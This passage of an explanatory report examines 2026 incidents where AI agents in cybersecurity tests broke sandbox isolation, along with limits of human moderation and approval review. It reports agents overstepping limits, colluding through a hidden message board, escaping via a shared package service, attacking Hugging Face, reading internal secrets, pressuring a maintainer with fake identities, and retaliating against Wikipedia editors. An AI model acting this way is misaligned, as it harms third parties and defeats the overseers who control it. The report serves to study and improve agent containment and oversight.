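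Most of these drawbacks come from the outer boundary. A programming agent needs software packages, documentation and somewhere to deliver its work, so removing any destination from the allowlist may block a legitimate task. Independent test runs don't rely on each other, so giving each its own network, as Harbor does, removes no capability that the task requires. Replacing a writable shared cache with one that only the company can fill requires little more than some extra administration. For parallel runs, strictly enforcing the inner boundary is therefore less disruptive than strictly enforcing the outer one.

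The forum agent is harder to isolate, because some operators want it to use what it reads. An operator could run two agents with separate memories, one that reads Moltbook and has access to nothing else, and one that handles mail and code but never visits the forum. Useful tips would then reach the second agent only when the operator passed them on by hand. This is less convenient, but a person would see each tip before an agent with access to the operator's mail could act on it.

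## Has the separation held in practice?

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice system. At OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, the agents ran without some of the safeguards in the public versions of the models, because the testers wanted to see the most the models could do.

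Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped these cases together. He notes that OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's had an internet connection by mistake, and the institute had opened the connection on purpose. His list covers only the outer boundary, but at OpenAI the inner boundary between agents failed first.

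| Type and case | Intended boundary | Size | Time until discovery | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary: UK AI Security Institute, July | None to the internet; a sandbox around the institute's own systems | 10 of 122 runs | Up to 3 days | The institute's security team | The institute stopped all runs |
| Misconfigured boundary: Anthropic, April to July | No internet access | 6 of 141,006 runs | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests |
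| Misconfigured boundary: Google, May | No internet access | 3 companies entered | 2 to 3 months | The testing firm Irregular, which told Google | The model stopped by itself, according to Google |
| Overlooked shared channel: OpenAI, May to July | No contact between runs | About 1,200 agents in July | About 2 weeks, but nearly 10 weeks until OpenAI understood its importance | An internal team | OpenAI stopped the runs, after an earlier repair had failed |
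| Boundary overcome: OpenAI, July | No internet access | About 700 agents | 9 days | Hugging Face, then an OpenAI alarm | OpenAI stopped the runs |

### The institute's open-internet runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models that had open internet access, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

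Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So Mythos 5 must have acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in 44 runs.

No isolation failed here. The sandbox existed to protect AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. What the runs measure is how often agents go where they shouldn't when nothing stops them, and that determines how good a boundary has to be:

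expected breaches = runs × share of runs that try × share of those that get through

In 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8.2%), the agent tried to get past the boundary. At that rate, agents would try in about 820 of 10,000 such runs, so a boundary would have to stop all but one in 820 attempts to keep the expected number of breaches to one. A boundary that stops 99% of attempts would let about eight through.

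The 8.2% figure is surely too high for ordinary work. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and messages on a public website, and later agents found and reused them.

AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. The alarm came from general network monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents themselves.

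### One misconfiguration, four companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic meant its tests to have no internet access and told the models they had none, but some did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that builds and runs such tests. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, because a fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. In another run, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, before the hosting site removed it.

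Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, less than half the rate of one in 10,000 in the example of rare failures. But the 141,006 are all the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and presumably only a fraction of them had the faulty setup, so the failure rate within that fraction would be higher. The four runs with the same real target also illustrate why failures in a population tend to come in groups.

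The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse. The models took real systems for part of the exercise, since they had no reason to expect real ones. When signs to the contrary appeared, the three models reacted differently:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of the idea.
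- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic cautiously takes this as a sign that newer models behave better, though three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence. Google makes a similar claim for its Gemini model, which entered three companies' systems in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini stopped in all three cases. It is good that the model stopped by itself, but it had already entered the companies' systems by then.

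Meta and OpenAI had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by Irregular. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed person who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems. OpenAI's case, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, again involved a real website with the same name as a fictional company.

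Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue, so they are weak evidence that each company isolates its agents badly. They are much better evidence that one supplier's mistake can affect all of its customers.

"Misconfigured" may not be the right word. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that the internet access was there to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards. If so, the technicians may have built what they thought the customer wanted, and checking the settings against Irregular's own plan would have found nothing wrong. Only a test from inside the sandbox would have shown whether it could reach the internet.

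The discovery depended on a lucky sequence of events. OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its old runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular, which had not known about the open connection, then informed the other developers. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

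### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's agents had no internet access during these tests and were not allowed to contact each other. But they could all use an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had its own internet connection. It was a writable shared cache like the one in the four-agent example, but available to more than a thousand agents.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left the first message there on 12 May, asking the others for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the service. An internal team saw both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who later led the response did not learn how important they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an alarm on 27 June led staff to the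 message board, and that they decided the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' volume of activity brought down the package service, a production system that they had permission to use and that OpenAI's researchers relied on for their tests. A rate limit shared by all the agents would probably have kept it running. But the outage led OpenAI to open a security incident the next day. A limit that silently refused excess requests might have hidden the problem for longer, so it would have needed an alarm for unusual numbers of refusals.

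The security team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the message board. The tests then resumed. By 8 July, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuilt service, the agents had a new message board and new access to the internet. The repair had removed particular flaws, but every agent could still write to a single service that could itself reach the internet, which was what had made those flaws dangerous.

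The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine that week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two groups identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios, and copied four private code repositories.

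Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets. After an alarm on 19 July, OpenAI started an investigation and began to stop the runs. A day later it connected the activity to Hugging Face, nine days after the agents had first entered Hugging Face's production servers.

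The 700 participants are 58% of the agents on the message board. This percentage is not an estimate of *p* in the spread model, because most agents probably read many messages before they joined, and the count excludes agents that never found the board. The logs do contain real cases of what Wu and colleagues tested in their benchmark of inherited jobs. One agent stopped because it considered an action unauthorised, then went ahead after a second agent posted an approval that the second agent had no authority to give. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

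Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. Fewer agents would test the boundary if they had an accepted way to report that a task can't be done, and providing one would cost far less than a better sandbox.

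Like test runs, people's personal agents share channels, including email, chat and shared documents. In a passage that Willison quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green compares them to OpenAI's package service and concludes that they have what a worm needs. Nobody can close these channels, because people want their agents to use them.

### Which cases become public?

The public cases show that all these types of failure happen, but not how often isolation works, because tests that stay in their sandboxes don't make the news. A company with one breach in 1,000 runs gets the same headlines as a company with one in ten million. AISI and Anthropic are unusual in having published the number of runs, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many of those runs had the faulty connection.

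The record leaves out successes, which makes isolation look worse than it is, but it also leaves out failures. Google thought it didn't need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, which its review of 141,006 runs had either missed or not covered. OpenAI said nothing publicly about agents using DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board until Reuters reported it in September. Within hours, volunteers began to find more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

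The security company Manifold made the most systematic count, collecting 59 public incidents of harmful and unintended agent actions by 30 October. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days between the first action and the disclosure. If future disclosures are equally slow, fewer than half of the incidents that began in the 70 days before the count were public by then. The true delay is probably longer, since the median excludes incidents that are never disclosed. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

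Outside investigators have had limited access as well. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI gave the three researchers from METR and Redwood a few days at its offices and limited their investigation to roughly the week of the breach. Their remit excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, within two days in the worst cases, but these reports don't have to be public. The United States had no comparable requirement covering these events.

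Researchers also disagree about what to conclude from the cases about agents in general. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents, because testers asked the agents to hack and the agents did. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research group Apollo Research, considers it significant that similar behaviour appears at several developers, all of which have huge financial incentives to prevent it. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply AISI's 8.2% figure to an agent that sorts mail. It explains the unauthorised communication less well, because asking strangers for a missing file is not hacking, and OpenAI suspects that the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

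### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and later paused some training, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic plans more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing firms. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side. AISI used to allow internet access by default in these tests but now requires a justification for it. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

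OpenAI gave up the most in its response. The company locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the research model that had led the intrusion, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new network controls are supposed to prevent a single compromised service from providing access to the internet, a weakness that remained after the July repair. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the boundaries.

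Staff on duty are also now expected to pause the activity when a severe alarm comes in, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, so the default has changed from continuing to pausing. A large population of agents can still do a lot in half an hour. If the 70,000 messages and files were spread evenly over the seven days that METR and Redwood examined, the agents exchanged about 200 every 30 minutes.

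OpenAI's findings suggest that better safeguards would have helped a great deal. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In the formula for expected breaches, this lowers the share of runs that attempt one. But a test with these safeguards no longer measures everything the model can do, which is why they were left out.

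The other finding is that OpenAI's current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI now requires it for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so catching it again is an easy test. Chains of thought may also become less informative. Nolan reports that OpenAI found they reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour in Astra, the more capable model that it began to release in September.

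## How much agent activity can human moderators review?

OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to decide whether a severe alarm is false. A moderator on an agent forum faces thousands of posts a day, most of them harmless. How many of these a person sees depends on how the platform organises the work, which it can do in four basic ways.

| Way of reviewing | What a person sees | When | If moderators fall behind |
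|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before posting | Every item | Before other agents can read it | Posts wait, and the forum slows down |
| Review afterwards | Every item, eventually | After publication | Harmful items stay up longer |
| Review of flagged items | Only what software or users pick out | After the flag | Flags pile up, real and false alike |
| Random sampling | A small random share | Usually after publication | The sample shrinks and estimates get less precise |

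Approval before posting also limits the rate of posting across the whole forum, because agents can't publish more than the moderators approve. Random sampling removes very little, but it takes less work than any other way of finding out how much harm has gone unnoticed.

People who supervise coding agents face similar choices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found developers setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

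### The capacity condition

Let *λ* be the number of items that arrive per hour, *m* the number of moderators on duty and *μ* the number of items each of them can handle per hour. The moderators keep up only if

λ < mμ

A team of m moderators who each review μ items an hour can review mμ items an hour. If λ items arrive each hour and λ is larger than mμ, the backlog grows by λ − mμ items every hour, without limit. For example, ten moderators on duty at all times who each read 120 posts an hour can review 1,200. If 1,300 arrive each hour, the backlog after a week is 16,800 posts, and a new post waits 14 hours. Even if arrivals average exactly 1,200 an hour, the backlog tends to grow, because moderators can't make up for the time they spend idle in quiet minutes.

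For Moltbook, suppose that a moderator needs 30 seconds for a post and 15 for a comment:

31,629 posts × 30 seconds ≈ 264 hours a day

167,000 comments × 15 seconds ≈ 696 hours a day

Together that is 960 hours, or 120 eight-hour shifts. It would take 40 moderators working around the clock, without breaks. The post count is the daily average for the week after 25 February, while the comment count is the daily average for all 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. Few days had this combination, because agents wrote most of the comments in early February. But posts averaged about 32,800 a day over all 40 days, so 960 hours is close to the average daily workload.

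The best comparison with human forums is Reddit, where volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, as Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) concluded in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*. They used private logs of more than 800,000 actions by over 900 moderators in 126 Reddit communities, and estimated the length of each action from the time since the previous one. Most actions took less than a minute, so 15 to 30 seconds per review is a plausible assumption. Reading everything on Moltbook would take twice as many hours as Reddit's moderators worked, although Reddit had about 52 million daily users. Reddit's moderators don't read everything, however, and the 466 hours exclude unlogged work such as answering messages and discussing difficult cases.

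Volunteers could hardly do this work on Moltbook. Half of the moderators in the Reddit sample averaged 10 seconds a day or less, while the busiest tenth did 68% of the work and spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day on it. Even at 40 minutes each, Moltbook would need 1,440 volunteers to cover 960 hours of review a day. Paid staff are more realistic, and would cost about $7 million a year at $20 an hour, the median rate that Li and colleagues found for American freelance moderators. Meta could easily afford that.

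Peaks are harder to staff for. The 2.2 million comments of the busiest day would take over 9,000 hours to read, or about 1,150 shifts. If Moltbook had 50 moderators on duty around the clock, a quarter more than the average day requires, they could read only 288,000 comments on the peak day, even if they ignored all posts. Clearing the rest while keeping up with an average day's activity would take them another month. Many of the items are near-copies, so in practice a moderator could remove thousands with one decision. That works for spam, but not for a harmful idea that each agent puts in its own words.

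### Too late after 55 seconds

Moderators can keep up with the volume of posts and still review many of them only after the first comment has appeared. On Moltbook, the median first comment came 55 seconds after the post. A moderator who needs 30 seconds to read a post would have to open it within 25 seconds of publication to finish before then. Some moderators would therefore have to be idle, waiting for new posts, which takes more people than the 40 who can just about handle the volume.

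The 55 seconds apply only to the 40.4% of posts that received any comment. Of those, 80.6% had their first comment within five minutes. If a review ends five minutes after publication, another agent will therefore have already commented on about a third of all posts. The review probably comes too late for more posts than that, because agents can also read a post and act on it without commenting.

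Only approval before posting avoids the problem. The delay need not disrupt the agents much, because a ten-minute wait makes little difference to an agent that runs every half hour. But moderators still have to read every post unless the platform requires approval for only some of them.

A platform could, for example, hold each new agent's first post for review. The Passau data include 120,811 authors, which averages to about 3,000 new ones a day. Reading their first posts would take 25 hours a day, or about three shifts. In the week after 8 February, when 68,629 new agents appeared in the same data, the reading would have taken about ten shifts a day. An operator who knows the rule can also get past it by making the first post harmless.

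### Letting software choose what people see

Suppose that 1% of the 198,629 posts and comments on the average day are harmful. A program flags 95% of the harmful items and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. (These rates are invented.) Then:

harmful items flagged: 1,986 × 0.95 ≈ 1,887

harmless items flagged: 196,643 × 0.05 ≈ 9,832

share of flagged items that are harmful: 1,887 / 11,719 ≈ 16%

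Reviewing the flagged items at 30 seconds each takes 98 hours, so the program has cut the work from 120 shifts to about 12. If each item takes only 15 seconds, seven shifts are enough.

Five out of six flags are false alarms, even though the program is right 95% of the time, because there are 99 harmless items for each harmful one. When harm is more common, a larger share of the flags is correct, but there are more flags to review. An automated classification by Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 7.2% of about 2.5 million Moltbook posts and comments as malicious, a category that includes scams and privacy leaks. If 7.2% of items were harmful instead of 1%, about 60% of the flags would be correct, and the moderators would need 24 shifts.

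The program in the example also misses 99 harmful items a day, which no moderator sees unless somebody reports them. An operator who wants to get something past the program can keep rewording it. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40%.

A more serious problem arises if the flagging program runs on the same language model as the agents. An agent may post a false claim because its model misclassifies the claim as true, and a filter built on that model is then likely to make the same error. If the filter can't recognise half of the harmful items but still catches 95% of the rest, the number of missed items rises from 99 to about 1,040 a day. The moderators would probably not notice, because their queue consists mostly of false alarms and would get only 8% shorter.

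It is hard to say how much of this overlap exists on Moltbook, because only 1.5% of the agents name a language model in their profile. Of those, 89% name Claude. These agents may not be typical, but if Claude is anywhere near that common among all the agents, a filter built on Claude would be a poor choice. A different company's model might do better, although models from different companies are also more alike than is ideal.

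Random sampling helps here. If moderators read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged items a day, which takes about five hours, they should find one harmful item every two days when the filter works as intended. With the shared blind spot, they should find five or six a day and would know within days that the filter had a problem, provided they could recognise the harmful items themselves.

### How carefully do people look?

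This section has so far assumed that moderators make no mistakes, which research on automation gives little reason to expect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes findings that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually reliable, and that they tend to accept its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. The second tendency, called automation bias, might lead a moderator to approve an item because the filter didn't flag it.

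Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people have to click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file.

In the largest experiment on this question, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

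Anthropic ran this study to support a product decision, and the testers had little at stake because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the classifier would have blocked. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to be reassuring.

The testers were not much use as a second check either. They refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed but 15% of those it caught, which suggests that they and the classifier tend to miss some of the same commands, although 6 cases are too few to be sure.

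Dissanayake and colleagues tested a harder task, in which 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained an error that the visible tests did not detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the error in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A moderator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which decisions need a second review.

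Seeing the agent fail seemed to help participants find the hidden error, but not for long. They found it in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Outside the laboratory, people also approve more over time, but the reason is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

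Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but say they can't establish the cause. The agents received updates during those months, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which would be expected if agents were proposing changes faster than people could review them.

According to a summary posted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which isn't necessarily careless and may well be a better use of their attention.

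### Why people click "approve"

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not review its actions any more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords, without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one of the seven. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

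Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative. The answers were also self-reported, and people probably understate this habit.

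Human review is limited partly because many requests don't show enough information to be judged. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, people approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the person who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

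*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because they are tired and need to keep moving, not because they trust it more. Software that infers a preference from each approval, and stops asking about similar actions, could therefore be wrong about what the person wants. Refusing an action also has limited effect, because agents typically look for another way to do the same thing.

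### Fewer decisions, with more time for each

The evidence against routine approval is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that human review is useless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. Most of the individual requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The difference between the two rates suggests that people still use their judgment when a decision is large enough to warrant it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

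Some systems already ask people to approve a whole plan instead of every step. Software could also judge the risk of each action and ask a person only about the dangerous ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that this was the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and that no product used it. Anthropic's auto mode now comes close to this approach. It blocks actions that its classifier flags as risky, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

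Asking people for approval less often is probably not enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect. People can also reject a plan without spotting a danger in it, and many of those 39% may have wanted something else. None of these studies tested whether people reliably catch serious errors when they have few decisions to make and enough time for each.

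Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they take more time. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, and forum posts are easier to judge than code. But if a serious decision takes about 11 minutes, a moderator can make only about 44 in an eight-hour shift, so the platform has to choose carefully which cases moderators review.

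Reviewing accounts is a good place for forum moderators to start. According to automated labels from Zerhoudi and colleagues, ten of 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items. Reading those 141,258 items at 15 seconds each would take 589 hours, while reviewing the ten accounts for an hour each would take ten hours. The labels could be wrong, so a person has reason to check an account before suspending it. Even then, an operator can easily replace a suspended account.

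Changes to Moltbook's instruction files deserve even more attention, because they reach thousands of agents at once. Six changes are known from the platform's first five weeks. Reviewing each one for a full eight-hour day would have taken one person 48 hours, a twentieth of the time it takes to read an average day's posts and comments.

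## What happened when people moderated automated accounts?

Volunteers have moderated automated accounts on Wikipedia for more than twenty years. Moltbook needed moderation within days of its launch. In June 2026, a moderator of DSEWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki for programmers, suddenly faced thousands of posts from AI agents. The three sites differed most in how much moderators knew about the people behind the accounts.

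| | Wikipedia | Moltbook | DSEWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could moderators do? | Refuse a bot in advance, undo its edits, block its account | Delete posts and suspend accounts; the platform could also change the agents' instruction files | Delete pages |
| What could they see? | Every edit, plus the task and operator of each approved bot | Posts, votes and often an X handle, but not the operator's instructions | Edits, self-chosen names and server logs |
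| Who could stop the agents? | The operator or any administrator | The operator or the platform | OpenAI; the site could only shut out everyone without a password |
| What resulted? | Approved bots became part of routine upkeep; some unapproved agents went unnoticed for months | The platform deleted spam in bulk, but other harmful posts stayed up | Agents reposted what the moderator deleted |

### Wikipedia's bot policy

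Most Wikipedia bots are simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to repair links or to add a missing date to a maintenance notice. On the English edition, a bot normally goes through these steps:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot and states on its user page who runs it. Most operators use a pseudonym, but it belongs to an account with its own editing history.
2. The operator files a public request that describes the task, the number of pages it affects and how fast the bot will edit.
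3. The Bot Approvals Group, a small group of volunteers with experience of bots, examines the request. Other editors can comment.
4. A member of the group authorises a short trial, often of about 50 edits, and people check the results.
5. The group approves that one task. A different task needs a new request.
6. The bot then edits at a limited speed, roughly once every ten seconds for ordinary tasks and once every five seconds for urgent ones.
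7. If the bot malfunctions or does something outside its approved task, any administrator can block it immediately. The operator is responsible for repairing the damage.

Wikipedia's speed limit for bots is loose. One edit every ten seconds is 8,640 a day, so a single approved bot would need about 36 hours to make the 13,000 edits that overwhelmed DSEWiki. Most of Wikipedia's protection comes from approving each bot for a specific task. An administrator who sees a link-repair bot rewriting biographies can block it without first checking whether the new biographies are accurate.

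The trial is a limited safeguard because it can miss infrequent errors. If 1% of a bot's edits are bad and the errors are independent, a 50-edit trial has only a 39% chance of including at least one. This matters less for a simple program, because its errors usually repeat in similar cases and its operator can correct the rule that caused them. A language-model agent can handle the same kind of page well fifty times and badly the next time. It may also choose its own tasks, which makes them hard for the operator to describe in advance.

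### Bots that undo each other, and a bot that went missing

Approving each bot separately doesn't guarantee that the bots will work well together. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined ten years of reverts, which are edits that undo earlier ones. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of about 3 times each. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years. Bots that maintained links between language editions accounted for many of the cases.

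Bots also edit far more than most people, so 105 to 3 is not a fair comparison of how often they disagree. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis, looked at what the bots had been doing, and concluded that the great majority of these reverts were routine maintenance. For example, if a page moves twice, one bot may update a link after the first move and another may change it back after the second. This counts as a revert, although both bots worked as intended. A moderator who relies on an automatic count of conflicts between agents would probably investigate many such false alarms.

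Geiger and Halfaker's earlier paper, *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), is more directly about moderation. It studied ClueBot NG, a bot that detects vandalism and usually reverts it within seconds. The bot went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks each time, which gave the researchers a natural experiment. While it was down, bad edits took almost twice as long to be reverted. People and other tools eventually reverted the edits that ClueBot NG would have caught, but much more slowly.

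Human moderators worked well as a backup for the software but were slow when they had to replace it. In the spread model, doubling the time until correction, *D*, doubles the reproduction number. Vandalism on Wikipedia doesn't usually make readers vandalise other pages, so the delay did limited damage there. On an agent forum, the same delay could cause an outbreak to grow when it would otherwise have died out.

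### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, an AI agent with the account name TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI topics. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent. The agent disclosed on its user page that it used AI, and editors accepted some of its changes. Around 6 March, an editor flagged one of its articles as probable language-model output. When editors asked, the agent admitted that it had not applied for bot approval.

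Wikipedia blocked the account. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent then criticised the editors in a series of blog posts and filed a conduct complaint against some of them. Gizmodo quotes the agent's claim that it had edited for weeks before anyone objected, but if the dates from IBTimes UK are right, it had edited for less than a week. The agent also claimed on the blog that it had chosen its own articles and published changes without human approval.

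Wikipedia's editors normally use talk pages to reach the person behind an account. Here the agent itself answered, and the conversation created more work for the volunteers. One editor tried to halt the agent with text that is supposed to stop any agent running on Claude, but it didn't work. The block stopped the edits without needing the agent's agreement or a reply from Jacobs.

Later that month, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline on language models. The old one only prohibited writing whole new articles with AI. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, editors may now use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, but they must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own. Lebleu, the volunteer who proposed the guideline, said one reason for it was that agents can work around the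 clock.

The effect of the guideline is hard to measure. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports figures from Lebleu and the detection company Pangram, whose software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15 or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu points out that the fall could come from the new rules or from models whose text is harder to detect. Part of early 2026 also came before the guideline. Most of the flagged text came from new editors, many of whom were presumably pasting from a chatbot, so the figures are weak evidence about autonomous agents.

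An agent's behaviour can reveal that it is automated even when its writing doesn't. Lebleu mentions an editor who created five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes. But an operator can easily remove this clue by slowing the agent down. Lebleu also says that Claude has sometimes refused to write a Wikipedia article because Wikipedia's policies forbid it. These refusals stop some unwanted articles before moderators see them, but operators can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

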